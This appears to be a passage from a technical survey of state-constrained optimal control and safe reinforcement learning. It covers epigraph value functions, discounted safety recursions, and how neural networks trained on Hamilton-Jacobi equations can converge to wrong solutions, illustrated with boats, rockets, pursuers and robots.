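The second expression, g − w, keeps w from falling below the present value of g, since the present state is part of the path. Where w is greater than g, either the largest value of g is still to come or the budget limits the agent, so the first expression must be 0 and w stays constant along the best path. Where w equals g, g is at its largest now, and w may fall as the agent moves on. At time T no actions remain, and w is the larger of the final overspend and the final value of g.

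The term −ℓ ∂w/∂z accounts for the budget z falling at rate ℓ. An extra unit of budget lowers the overspend by one unit and leaves g unchanged, so −∂w/∂z lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 where the safety constraint alone determines w and 1 where the cost alone does. Zidani shows similarly that, in smooth problems with an end-point constraint, the slopes of w at the end of an optimal path combine those of the cost and the constraint function, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The multiplier used for constrained Markov decision processes has no such upper limit.

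### Why no inward-pointing condition is needed

The auxiliary function w is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope stays below some fixed bound on any bounded region. If two paths start near each other and follow the same schedule of actions, the distance between them grows by a factor of at most e^(LT), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The costs and the values of g along the two paths then differ by at most a constant times the initial distance, and taking maxima and minima cannot increase this difference. The argument fails for ϑ because a schedule that is allowed from one start may be forbidden from the other, which is why ϑ needed the inward-pointing condition. With w, the same schedule is available from both starts, and its score is at most slightly worse from one than from the other.

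The theorem rules out jumps in w, but w can still be very steep over a long horizon, because the bound on its slope includes the factor e^(LT). With L = 1 and T = 10, this factor is about 22,000.

Uniqueness also holds without a boundary condition. The equation for w applies at every state, allowed or forbidden, so both viscosity tests apply on the edge of the allowed set. This removes the false solution in the zero-width slot example, where Soner's definition required no subsolution test. For a boat lined up with the slot, w is max(−z, 0), and the smallest budget z with w ≤ 0 is 0, the correct value.

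Altarovici and colleagues prove uniqueness through a comparison principle, which also limits the effect of errors in the data. If two problems have the same dynamics and running costs, and their constraint functions and final values of w each differ by at most δ, their solutions differ by at most δ everywhere. For instance, moving the rocks by 0.01 changes w by at most 0.01, but it can still change ϑ from 1 to infinity for a boat that could only just reach clear water.

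### Paths that no schedule attains

The proof of the theorem used a schedule that attains the minimum in w. To guarantee that one exists, Altarovici and colleagues assume that the available pairs (f, −ℓ) of state velocity and negative running cost form a convex set at each state. This means that any mixture of two available pairs is also available. The braking car meets this condition because it can accelerate at any rate between −1 and 1 and its running cost does not depend on the action.

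Their counterexample is a point that moves forward at speed 1 while its sideways speed is either 1 or −1. By switching direction at regular intervals, the point can follow a zigzag that stays within 1/(2n) of a straight line, for any n. But it can never follow the line itself, which would require a sideways speed of 0. If only the line is allowed, every path breaks the constraint and ϑ is infinite. Yet the zigzags break it by as little as one likes, so w is 0 for any sufficient budget, and the formula gives a finite cost where no safe plan exists. (The paper's own corridor narrows to zero width at only one point. A path that switches ever faster as it nears that point can get through, so the example needs a corridor with zero width over some length.)

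Part of the theorem still holds without convexity. If w < 0 for a given budget, some schedule scores below 0, so it is safe and within budget. *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* therefore places ϑ between the smallest budget with w ≤ 0 and the greatest lower bound of the budgets with w < 0. In the zigzag example, w never falls below 0, so the upper bound is infinite.

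The same guide weakens the assumption to allow for costs that depend on the action. Suppose f = u and ℓ = u², with u between −1 and 1. The pairs (u, −u²) form a curve, which is not a convex set. If the agent may also discard budget, the available pairs fill a convex region under the curve, and discarding budget never lowers the cost. An agent that acts at a fixed, finite number of moments avoids the problem under the usual continuity assumptions, because it cannot switch arbitrarily fast.

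### Endless tasks, opponents and chance

For a task with no end time and a discount rate λ, Altarovici and colleagues let the budget follow

dz/ds = λz − ℓ(x, u)

Unspent budget grows at the rate λ because a later cost counts for less. The auxiliary function compares the discounted total cost minus z with the largest value of e^(−λs) g(x(s)) along the path. It satisfies

max{ −λw + min over u of [ ∇w · f + (λz − ℓ) ∂w/∂z ], g − w } = 0

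The equation printed in the 2013 paper lacks the term with λz, as does the corresponding expression in Wang and colleagues, who use the same budget with λ = −ln γ. The term is necessary. If the running cost is a constant c and there is no danger anywhere, then w = c/λ − z for small budgets, and the first expression is −c + λz − λz + c = 0. Without the extra term, it would equal λz, so a network trained to make the shorter expression zero would learn the wrong function.

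The discounted version has two limitations. First, its theorem requires λ to exceed the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the cost, which are 1 for the car. A cost one time unit ahead then counts for less than 37 per cent of its full value, although the car needs two time units to reach the wall. Second, e^(−λs) g fades to 0 as s grows, so its largest value over an endless path is never negative. This makes w equal to 0 on the whole epigraph, so the designer cannot require a safety margin of the form w ≤ −δ.

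In the two-player extension, an opponent chooses disturbances such as gusts of wind. The agent can react to the disturbances so far but cannot foresee later ones. The equation also takes a maximum over the opponent's actions, and w ≤ 0 means some strategy keeps the agent safe and within budget against every disturbance.

Random disturbances complicate the budget, because individual runs can exceed z even when the average cost is z. *Optimal management of pumped hydroelectric production with state constrained optimal control* (2019) treats such a problem for a system with two reservoirs. It adds a second control that raises or lowers the budget in response to the noise without changing its average, so runs with favorable noise can offset runs with unfavorable noise. *Lax Formulae for Efficiently Solving Two Classes of State-Constrained Optimal Control Problems* (2021) uses the extra variable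 for problems in which the agent also chooses when to stop.

### A boat, a rocket and an aircraft

Altarovici and colleagues tested the method on a boat in a canal with banks at y = −2 and y = 2. The current flows at a speed of 2 − y²/2, which is 2 in midstream and 0 at the banks, while the boat's own speed is at most 1. The boat must avoid two rectangular obstacles and be at an island of radius 0.25 at time 10, using as little fuel as possible. In part of the canal, the current is faster than the boat, so a boat just upstream of an obstacle may be unable to turn back.

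Fuel use is proportional to the boat's own speed, which simplifies the minimum over actions. The engine should run at full speed where the length of ∇w, the gradient in the two position variables, exceeds −∂w/∂z, and should be off where it is smaller. The grid had 70 points in each position coordinate and in the budget, or 343,000 in all. The budget axis extended to 10, the most fuel the boat could burn in the time available. The value of ϑ at each position is the smallest budget with w ≤ 0, and a map of the results shows the starting points from which the boat cannot reach the island. The paper gives no error measurements or computing times for this example.

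*An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* compares the epigraph method with a more precise shooting method on a test problem. A rocket with three state variables (altitude, speed and mass) must climb as high as possible without exceeding a speed limit or using more than 40 per cent of its initial mass as fuel. With the budget as a fourth variable, the epigraph method solved the problem on grids of 20 and 40 points per axis in less than a minute. The shooting method adjusts a guess at the initial slopes of the value function until the resulting path meets the optimality conditions. The coarser grid gave a flight time of 0.175, in the problem's units, compared with 0.202 from the shooting method, an error of about 14 per cent. But the coarse solution had the right sequence of phases, and it provided a starting guess from which the shooting method converged in 43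 iterations.

*Value function and optimal trajectories for a maximum running cost control problem* (2018) applies the approach to an aircraft abandoning a landing in dangerous winds, modeled with five state variables. The objective is to maximize the flight's lowest altitude. As Zidani presents it, the agent controls how fast the angle between the wing and the oncoming air changes.

### Reading off a policy

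Once w is known, the agent can start with the budget z = ϑ(0, x) and use w to choose its actions. At each step, it computes the next state and budget for every available action and takes the action that gives the lowest w. Zidani states that the resulting paths converge to an optimal path as the time step shrinks. The policy depends on the remaining budget as well as the state, so the agent has to track both.

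The initial budget z affects both the cost and the safety of the policy. Suppose a boat is at y = 1 with one move left before the gate. With z = 1, max{ |y′| − z, g(y′) } is lowest at y′ = 1, and the boat just clears the rocks. With z = 2, the minimum is at y′ = 1.5, which adds 0.5 to the cost and gives the boat 0.5 of clearance. With z = 0.5, the minimum is at y′ = 0.75, where the boat exceeds its budget by 0.25 and violates the constraint by the same amount, so it hits the rocks. An agent that underestimates ϑ and sets its budget too low can therefore follow an unsafe policy even where a safe plan exists.

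The convergence result in *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* requires the error in the approximate w to shrink faster than the step h between the agent's decisions. A standard grid scheme has an error of the order of the square root of its own time step, so the scheme's time step must shrink faster than h². For example, if the agent decides every 0.1 time units, the scheme's time step should be well below 0.01.

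The convergence result covers the paths but not necessarily the actions. Several actions may give the same lowest value, and the algorithm picks one arbitrarily, so its choices can oscillate. In the rocket example, the thrust oscillated strongly, mainly while the rocket was at its speed limit, and a finer grid did not remove the oscillations. On a real machine, such rapid switching could cause wear, so the designer might need a rule for breaking ties.

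### One more dimension

The method adds a dimension to a grid whose size already grows exponentially with the number of variables. With M points per axis, n variables require Mⁿ points. For M = 101, adding the budget to the car's two variables increases the grid from 10,201 points to about a million, which is easy to handle. A robot arm is much harder because each joint usually contributes both a position and a velocity, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes. An arm with three joints has six variables, and adding the budget increases its grid from about a trillion points to more than 10¹⁴. Storing one eight-byte number per point would take about 860 terabytes for a single moment in time.

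The work can also grow exponentially with the number of motors, because a computer that tries Mᵤ values for each of m motors has to compare Mᵤᵐ actions at every grid point. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, since the usual stability condition limits how far the state can move in one step relative to the grid spacing. Halving the spacing therefore multiplies the work by 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 16 for the car with its budget and 256 for the arm.

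Altarovici and colleagues point out that only the surface w = 0 matters, so a scheme that follows this surface and skips the rest of the grid needs little more computation than one in the original dimension. When there is no running cost, as with the rocket, the budget never changes along a path, so the computer can solve a separate problem in the original variables for each value of z. Zidani also caps w at a small positive number η, which confines the computation to states within a distance η of the allowed set. None of these techniques prevents computation from growing exponentially with the number of original variables, which is why later work trains networks to approximate w.

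Another option is to search over actions without a grid of states. *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* describes optimistic planning, which computes w for one starting point and one budget. The algorithm divides the set of possible action sequences into boxes and simulates the sequence at the centre of each. It uses the Lipschitz constants to calculate how much better any other sequence in the box could be, and repeatedly splits the box that could contain the lowest value. In a test on the boat problem with two obstacles, it found safe routes to the island from three starting points, with 40 time steps and a limit of 3,200 splits.

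The size of this search depends on the number of action variables and time steps, not on the number of state variables. But the error bound shrinks slowly when there are many steps. In a 40-step problem, if each split divides an interval into three, cutting the bound to a third takes 40 more splits along the same branch. The search also has to start again for each new state, whereas a table or network that stores w can be used for all states.

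## Discounting the safety value so that it can be learned

When there are no costs to limit, the budget drops out of the auxiliary function w. What remains is the safety value function S, the smallest worst future value of g that the agent can achieve:

S(x₀) = min over u₀, u₁, … of max{ g(x₀), g(x₁), g(x₂), … }

S is at most 0 exactly on the viability kernel. For the braking car at p = 0.6 and v = 1, S is 0.1, because full braking would stop the car 0.1 past the wall's position. S satisfies a Bellman equation, but many other functions also satisfy it over an infinite horizon, and temporal-difference learning may converge to any of them. Discounting makes the solution unique, but that solution is no longer S.

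### An equation with too many solutions

As in the equation for w, the worst value of g comes either now or later, so

S(x) = max{ g(x), min over u of S(f(x, u)) }

Let C be any number above the maximum of g. If S is replaced by C everywhere, the right-hand side becomes max{g(x), C}, which is C, so the constant function C also satisfies the equation. If there are any forbidden states, C is positive, and every state is doomed according to this solution. For any number c, the function max{S, c} is also a solution.

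Every wrong solution is too cautious. Any solution W is at least as large as g, and from every state some action leads to a state where W is no larger. An agent that keeps taking such actions never meets a value of g above W at its starting state, so W cannot be smaller than S. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, prove a similar result when g is replaced by a yes-or-no failure signal. Apart from the solution that marks every state as unsafe, each solution marks as safe a region where the agent can stay safe forever and which it cannot enter from outside. For example, if a boat can sail on either of two unconnected lakes, one solution marks the first lake as safe and the second as unsafe, although both are safe.

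A fixed end time removes the ambiguity, because S must then equal g at time T and can be computed backwards from there. This end condition matters because, as *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows, every sufficiently regular solution of the continuous-time equation is the value function of some task, given a suitable condition at the final time. An infinite horizon has no final time at which to impose such a condition.

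With a table, the designer could instead start from the guess S = g. After n sweeps the table holds the worst value of g over the next n steps, and these values rise towards S. A neural network is harder to control, because its early estimates will be too high in some places. Suppose the agent can cycle forever through states with g = −1, and the network estimates their value as −0.7. The target is then max{−1, −0.7} = −0.7, so further training does not correct the error.

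### Averaging in the present

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, repaired the recursion by mixing in the present value of g:

S(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ max{ g(x), min over u of S(f(x, u)) }

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and the agent's score is the current value of g.

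The right-hand side is a contraction. If two candidate functions differ by at most d at every state, their minima over the next states also differ by at most d, since both minima run over the same actions. Taking the maximum with g does not increase this difference, multiplying by γ reduces the bound to γd, and adding (1 − γ)g to both leaves the difference unchanged. The equation therefore has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated sweeps from any bounded guess converge to it. The constant C no longer solves the equation, because the right-hand side is now (1 − γ)g + γC, which is less than C.

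Fisac and colleagues checked safe sets learned this way against analytic and numerical solutions. They also trained policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, three times the practical limit for grids. However, the function they learned differs slightly from S.

Suppose g is −1 on every allowed state and +1 on a failure state that the agent can never leave. A state that can stay safe forever has the value −1, as it should. At the failure state the value is 1. One step before an unavoidable failure it is −(1 − γ) + γ = −1 + 2γ, and k steps before, it is

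−1 + 2γᵏ

The true S is 1 at all of these doomed states. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value falls below 0 at k = 69, so an agent that judges safety by the sign mistakes a state doomed to fail in 69 steps for a safe one. If the agent is a robot that acts 50 times a second, it gets 1.4 seconds of warning.

The error arises because the recursion averages. On a path that gets steadily worse until step k, the discounted value is a weighted average of g at all the steps up to k, so a long stretch of good values can outweigh a single bad value. The scale of g therefore matters, which it did not for S. If the failure state has g = 9 instead of 1, the sign stays correct for failures up to 229 steps ahead.

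For the braking car, the error from discounting depends heavily on γ. Suppose the car chooses an action every 0.1 time units and starts at v = 1, where the kernel ends at p = 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is 0.019 below S near that boundary, so the apparent boundary moves to about 0.519. With γ = 0.9, it moves to about 0.657, and a car at p = 0.6, which is outside the kernel, gets a value of −0.057 and is wrongly classified as safe.

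### A discount that keeps the sign

Another recursion discounts the future value but leaves the present g alone:

S(x) = max{ g(x), γ min over u of S(f(x, u)) }

Its solution is the largest γᵗg(xₜ) along a path, minimized over all achievable paths. Multiplying g by the positive number γᵗ doesn't change its sign, so the solution is positive exactly where a violation is unavoidable. The contraction proof carries over with the same factor γ.

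In the example with the absorbing failure, this recursion gives γᵏ at a state doomed k steps ahead. At a state that can stay safe forever it gives exactly 0, because −γᵗ rises towards 0 as t grows. The discounted auxiliary function for endless tasks lost its margin in the same way. With γ = 0.99, the two recursions compare as follows:

| State | True S | Fisac's recursion | Sign-preserving recursion |
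|---|---|---|---|
| Safe forever | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Doomed, 10 steps ahead | 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Doomed, 69 steps ahead | 1 | −0.0003 | 0.50 |
| Doomed, 300 steps ahead | 1 | −0.90 | 0.05 |

Papers disagree about the origin of the sign-preserving form. Ganai and colleagues credit it to *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, which they date to 2018, a year before Fisac's paper. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) credit it to Choi and colleagues and describe Akametalu's value function as only an approximation. Both discounts remain in use. EpiFlow uses the sign-preserving one, while Rao and colleagues base their joint treatment of safety and reward on Fisac's.

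### What a network can tell apart

A correct sign is of limited use if the network's error is larger than the value. Under the sign-preserving recursion, every state in the kernel has the value 0, so small errors push some safe states above 0 and others below. The designer therefore has to treat values up to some tolerance, say 0.05, as safe, and this includes the state that is bound to fail in 300 steps. Its value rises as the failure approaches, but by then the failure is unavoidable.

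The missing margin also affects the choice of action. Two actions that keep the agent safe both have value 0, even if one passes very close to an obstacle and the other stays well clear. Fisac's recursion can give them different values, because it keeps negative values on safe states.

In the example, the two recursions contain the same information, since −1 + 2γᵏ is γᵏ doubled and shifted down by 1. Ganai and colleagues note that the recursions are identical when g is 0 on allowed states and 1 on forbidden ones. Moving the threshold for Fisac's value from 0 to −0.95 would catch the failure 300 steps ahead. But this works only because every safe state in the example has the value −1. Usually g varies, and a robot standing safely close to a wall might have a value of −0.05. A threshold strict enough to reject the doomed state at −0.90 would also reject this robot's state.

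Castellano and colleagues encountered the threshold problem in an experiment with a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. They trained a network with Fisac's recursion at γ = 0.9999 and allowed only actions whose learned value exceeded a safety margin. The resulting policies were safe in every test episode only when the margin was large, and then few actions remained available. Their method keeps the undiscounted equation and trains a classifier on safe and unsafe labels. To keep the classifier from labeling everything unsafe, they give it a small set of states near the upright position known to be safe. This method had fewer failures in training, and its policies were almost perfectly safe while leaving more actions available.

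The discount probably explains little of that difference. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and 0.9999²⁰⁰ is 0.98, so even a failure at the end of an episode keeps nearly its full weight. The more likely cause is error in the trained network.

Both recursions are easier to use when doomed states fail quickly. If every doomed state fails within 68 steps, Fisac's value has the right sign throughout the example at γ = 0.99. If every doomed state fails within 100 steps, the sign-preserving value is at least 0.37 on all of them, so a threshold at half that value tolerates errors of 0.18. A bound on the time to failure is the same kind of assumption that Massiani and colleagues needed for a finite penalty.

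Where no such limit exists, some states are mislabelled at every γ below 1, but there may be very few. In the unstable system from the discussion of penalties, a trajectory that starts δ outside the kernel fails after ln(1/δ) time units. With a time step of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, Fisac's recursion mislabels only the states within about 0.001 of the kernel. The band of mislabelled states is much wider in a system that drifts slowly towards failure, such as a drone that no longer has enough charge to get home.

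### Why a discount factor near 1 slows learning

The obvious remedy is to raise γ. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) proves that, for every fixed policy, the discounted safety value converges to the undiscounted one as γ goes to 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) proves a similar limit for the best policy as well, and then assumes that γ is close enough to 1. Neither result establishes how close γ must be for a given system.

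A higher γ slows training, because each sweep is guaranteed to shrink the error only by a factor of γ. At γ = 0.99, cutting the error to 1% of its initial value takes up to 459 sweeps, and in the example the value has the correct sign for failures up to 68 steps ahead. At γ = 0.999, the sign is correct up to 692 steps ahead, but the same reduction in error takes up to 4,603 sweeps. The errors that persist are false alarms. If the network overestimates the value of a safe loop by 1, the overestimate is still 0.99 after one sweep at γ = 0.99, and it never shrinks at γ = 1.

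Fitting errors also build up. If each update adds an error of up to ε, the final error can be as large as ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 1,000ε at γ = 0.999. This is a worst case, but a γ chosen to remove the bias can introduce a network error larger than that bias. A common compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it during training.

Chen and colleagues tested this compromise on a simulated humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They trained a walking policy, disturbed the robot at the start of each episode, and then trained networks to predict whether it would lose its balance under that policy. With Fisac's recursion, and γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99, the network classified 49 per cent of the states that led to a fall as safe. A one-step version of their own method, which lacks Fisac's averaging term, misclassified 47 per cent of them, so the averaging cannot be the main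 cause of the errors. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the one-step target, which propagates information about a fall back by only one step per update.

Their full method looks further ahead. It draws a random number of steps n, records the largest g over the next n steps of the run, and takes the larger of that value and the network's estimate for the state reached at the end. It uses the estimate only with probability δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1, which makes the update a contraction. With their settings, n averages about 100 and each sweep multiplies the error by about 0.5, ignoring the cap that finite recordings put on n. Fisac's recursion at γ = 0.99 guarantees only a factor of 0.99. The network misclassified only 0.2 per cent of the doomed states as safe.

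The advantage was smaller on a real robot, where the rates were 20 per cent against 45 for balance and 31 against 72 when the robot also had to avoid thrown balls. For balance, a much shorter lookahead did slightly better still, perhaps because noisy sensor readings made distant events hard to predict. The method evaluates a given policy but does not by itself find a safer one.

### Safety as an ordinary sum of costs

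The recursions so far take a maximum over time, whereas standard reinforcement learning adds up costs. *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sum can also give the exact answer. The paper mainly treats the problem of reaching a target. In the version for avoiding one, the agent incurs a running cost c that is 0 on allowed states and positive on forbidden ones, and it minimises the total discounted at a rate λ. As with a cumulative safety limit of zero, the total is 0 only if the agent never incurs a cost, so at any λ the value is 0 for safe states and positive for states from which a violation is unavoidable.

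They prove that this value function is the only bounded viscosity solution of the discounted HJB equation. For a time step σ, the corresponding Bellman update is a contraction with factor e^(−λσ), so ordinary value iteration finds the solution. A simulator only approximates the motion and the cost within each step, so they also prove that the solutions of the approximate Bellman equations converge to the viscosity solution as σ shrinks to zero. For smooth functions, they show that the Bellman residual divided by σ tends to the HJB residual. In experiments on the same dynamics as the braking car, learned value functions approached the grid solution.

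These results give the learning of reachable sets a sound theoretical basis, but the practical difficulty remains. If the agent receives a penalty of 1 − γ per step in the absorbing failure state, its total discounted penalty from k steps away is γᵏ, the same number as under the sign-preserving recursion. When k is large, this is close to 0, so the state is hard to distinguish from a safe state, whose value is exactly 0. The contraction factor e^(−λσ) also approaches 1 as the time step shrinks, so a more accurate simulation needs more sweeps.

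Solanki and colleagues slightly overstate the similarity when they call the avoidance problem "entirely analogous" to reaching a target. Avoidance needs the convexity assumption that Altarovici and colleagues make, since in their zigzag example the lowest total is 0 although no safe path exists. In the follow-up, El-Hajj and colleagues prove the corresponding contraction and uniqueness results for the sign-preserving discount in continuous time.

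### Many solutions even for linear systems

All these uniqueness proofs apply only to bounded functions. The contraction argument starts from the largest difference between two candidate solutions, which can be infinite if costs grow without limit. Costs do grow this way in a familiar control problem, the one with linear dynamics and a quadratic running cost.

Suppose a single state follows dx/dt = x + u with running cost x² + u², no discounting and no constraint. Substituting V = px² into the HJB equation gives the best action u = −px and the condition p² − 2p − 1 = 0, so p is either 1 + √2 or 1 − √2. Both values make the HJB residual zero everywhere. From any nonzero start, the controlled state obeys dx/dt = −√2 x and settles at 0 when p = 1 + √2, but obeys dx/dt = √2 x and runs off to infinity when p = 1 − √2. The second V is also negative away from x = 0, which is impossible because the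 running cost is a sum of squares.

*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that with n state variables the equation for V has at least "2n choose n" solutions, which is 2 for one variable, 6 for two and 924 for six. The equation leads to a matrix with 2n eigenvectors, and any n of them yield a solution. The eigenvalues come in pairs, λ and −λ, and those of the n chosen eigenvectors become the growth rates of the controlled system. The system settles only if all n rates are negative, and that choice gives the right solution. The theorem assumes that the actions can steer every part of the state and that every part eventually affects the cost.

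Discounting doesn't reduce the number of quadratic solutions to a linear problem. You et al. show that a discounted linear problem has the same quadratic solutions as an undiscounted one with somewhat more stable dynamics. At most one of these solutions stabilizes the system, and none does if the discount is too strong.

In practice, a network can learn a wrong solution. You et al. trained one on two copies of the system above, using 10,000 random states and minimising the residual of the HJB equation. The mean squared residual fell below 0.0001, but the network had learned the unstable solution, and its policy drove the state away from 0. Fixing the correct value on a circle around the origin would not have ruled this out. The undiscounted equation involves only the slopes of V, so adding a suitable constant to the unstable solution gives another solution that matches the correct value on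 the circle.

They instead build the network so that its output is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else, whatever its weights. Without discounting, any solution of this form makes the system stable. On a simulated drone, their controller had an average cost of 8.6, compared with 362 for an earlier method that gradually changes the discount during training. The design suits tasks that end at rest. For tasks that don't, such as walking, You and colleagues suggest a better starting point for the network, or methods that optimise the policy directly.

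## Training a network on the equation itself: a boat, a pursuer and five agents

Tayal and colleagues train a physics-informed neural network to approximate w from its equation alone. Such a network learns the solution of a differential equation by reducing the residual at randomly chosen points. The method needs a model of the dynamics but no recorded runs. In the experiment by You and colleagues, a network had learned an unstable solution even though its residual was tiny. Tayal and colleagues remove that ambiguity by fixing an end time T, which supplies the final values that an infinite-horizon problem lacks. The equation can still have wrong solutions that have kinks in different places from the right one.

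### From the equation to a loss

The network takes a time, a state and a budget, and its output w_θ(t, x, z) is an estimate of w. The subscript θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Automatic differentiation, a standard feature of machine-learning software, gives the exact slopes of the network with respect to its inputs, so the computer can put w_θ into the equation for w and evaluate the residual at any point. The loss there is the residual's absolute value. At points with t = T, training adds a fixed weight times

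| w_θ(T, x, z) − max{ φ(x) − z, g(x) } |

Without this second term, a large constant would solve the equation, as it does over an infinite horizon.

The residual contains a minimum over actions. Because the running cost here depends only on the state, only ∇w_θ · f(x, u) has to be minimized, and this minimum often has a simple formula. In the boat experiment, the boat can add any velocity u of length at most 1 to the current. The smallest value of ∇w_θ · u is then minus the length of ∇w_θ, so the computer doesn't have to search over actions.

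Training begins with all sampled times equal to T, so the network first learns only the final values. The range of sampled times then extends backwards until it covers 0 to T. Because the equation determines earlier values from later ones, this order gives the network roughly correct values at later times before it has to fit the earlier ones.

The network is small, with three hidden layers of 256 units. Tayal and colleagues used 65,000 training points for each system and between 250,000 and 460,000 training epochs. Their largest problem has 20 state variables, which together with time and budget make 22 inputs. A grid over those inputs would need about 4 million points even with only two per axis, so the network has to interpolate across very large gaps between its samples.

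### From the learned function to an action

The policy takes the action that minimises ∇w_θ · f(x, u) and so lowers w_θ fastest. The boat therefore always goes at full speed in the direction of −∇w_θ.

To compute this action, the agent first finds a budget, the smallest z with w_θ(t, x, z) ≤ δ, where δ is zero or slightly negative to allow for errors in the network. More budget never raises the true w, so the agent can use binary search, which narrows a range of 15 to less than 0.01 in eleven halvings. The network's design does not guarantee that w_θ behaves the same way, so the search relies on training to have produced this. If no budget satisfies the condition, the method treats the state as unsafe and its cost as infinite.

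The agent repeats the search at each new state, so it doesn't have to track how much of its budget it has used. It always acts on the smallest budget that is sufficient according to the network, which matters later for the safety check.

### How a small residual can hide a wrong solution

Suppose a walker stands at position x between −1 and 1, moves at a speed of at most 1 and wants to reach either end as soon as possible. The HJB equation is |V′| = 1, with V = 0 at both ends, and the correct solution is V = 1 − |x|.

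The function W rises from 0 at x = −1 to 0.5 at x = −0.5, falls back to 0 at x = 0, and repeats the same shape on the right. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at its three kinks, so it satisfies the equation at every other point. But it gives a cost of 0 at the centre, where the walker is a full unit of time from either end. Zigzags with more and smaller teeth also satisfy the equation at almost every point, so there are infinitely many wrong solutions. *Finite-difference least square methods for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations using neural networks* (Esteve-Yagüe, Tsai and Massucco, 2024) illustrates the problem with four solutions of the same equation on the interval from 0 to 1.

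The viscosity tests accept V and reject W at the bottom of its valley, but the training loss contains no such test.

A smooth network has to round off each kink, which produces some residual. If it spreads each change of slope evenly over a width of 0.01, each kink adds about 0.0017 to the mean squared residual. V, with one kink, therefore scores 0.0017, and W, with three, scores 0.005. Both scores are low enough to suggest successful training, although W is wrong by 0.25 on average. The network can lower W's score further by sharpening the kinks, but removing the valley would first raise the loss, because the network would have to pass through functions with the wrong slope over a wide region. The upside-down solution |x| − 1 has exactly the same score as V.

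Networks do learn such solutions in practice. Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, studied a chase with a known exact solution. A pursuer moving at speed 1.2 follows an evader moving at speed 1 on a circle, or on a two- or four-dimensional space that wraps around in the same way. The value is the time to capture, capped at the time remaining. They trained four types of network ten times on each of the three spaces. One standard type, which received sines and cosines of the position as inputs, learned a wrong zigzag solution in all 30 of its runs. Its median loss on the circle was 0.00015, yet its value was within about 5 per cent of the truth in only 44 per cent of states there, and in 16 per cent of states in four dimensions.

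A network that also received the shortest distance between the players was right in all 30 runs. This input suits the game unusually well because the exact value depends on the position only through that distance. For most control problems, the designer has no comparable input to give the network.

The wrong values in the chase were too low, and Jimenez and colleagues explain why. A Lipschitz function that has the right boundary values and satisfies their equation at almost every point can never exceed the viscosity solution, because the equation is convex in the slopes. The same argument applies to the equation for w when there is no opponent, since it has the corresponding property. Errors in this direction are dangerous because a value of w that is too low can make a doomed state look safe. A real network's residual is never exactly zero, so it can also err upwards.

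Training backwards from the final time may help, but it doesn't rule out these errors. In the earlier example of a boat steering towards y = 0, the false solution |y| − r has the right final values. When a short time r remains, it differs from the true solution max(|y| − r, 0) by at most r, and only in a strip of width 2r. A network could learn the false solution from there, and the error would grow as training reached earlier times. Jimenez and colleagues call it an open question whether training in time order prevents such solutions.

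They also propose a test for detecting zigzag solutions. The true value in their game has peaks but no valleys, so they compare the value at a point with the values a small step away on either side. All 30 zigzag solutions clearly failed. The test would need changes before it could be used on w, which has genuine valleys. For example, the final value max{φ − z, g} has a valley wherever φ − z and g cross.

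### Losses that penalise the wrong solutions

One proposal is to reduce the largest residual instead of the average. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is $L^2$ Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, studied a class of HJB equations for systems with random noise. They measured the residual by the average of its p-th power, where p = 2 is the usual squared loss and a very large p approaches the largest residual. For n state variables and any p up to n/4, they constructed an example in which this average is arbitrarily small while the error is arbitrarily large, so the squared loss is unreliable for eight or more variables. They also proved that a small loss guarantees a small error if p is large enough, and that the required p grows in proportion to n.

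Their training method starts with random points, moves each one in 20 small steps towards a larger residual, and then trains the network on the resulting points. On a test problem with 100 variables, this cut the average relative error from 3.47 to 0.27 per cent, and with 250 variables from 6.74 to 0.95 per cent. Raising p instead gave an error of 54 per cent at p = 8, because the loss became hard to minimise.

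The result does not carry over directly to w, because the problem that Tayal and colleagues solve has no noise to smooth out the kinks in the value function. With kinks, the largest residual can be uninformative. In the walker example, every smooth function that is 0 at both ends has slope 0 somewhere in between, where its residual has size 1. The function that is 0 everywhere has a largest residual of 1, so none of them is better than it by this measure.

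Another approach changes the residual itself. Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues replace the exact slopes with differences between the network's values a distance h apart. For the walker, with the equation written as (V′)² − 1 = 0, their residual is

[ (V(x + h) − V(x − h)) / 2h ]² − 1 − α [ V(x + h) − 2V(x) + V(x − h) ] / 2h

where α is a positive constant. The last term treats peaks and valleys differently. Near the top of a peak the squared slope is below 1, but the second difference is negative, so the last term is positive and can make up the shortfall. A slightly rounded peak can therefore have zero residual. At the bottom of a symmetrical valley the squared slope is 0 and the last term is negative too, so the residual is below −1 however the network rounds the kink. Any sample within h of the valley can reveal the error. A network can start training with a large h, which makes valleys easy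 to find, and reduce it later for accuracy.

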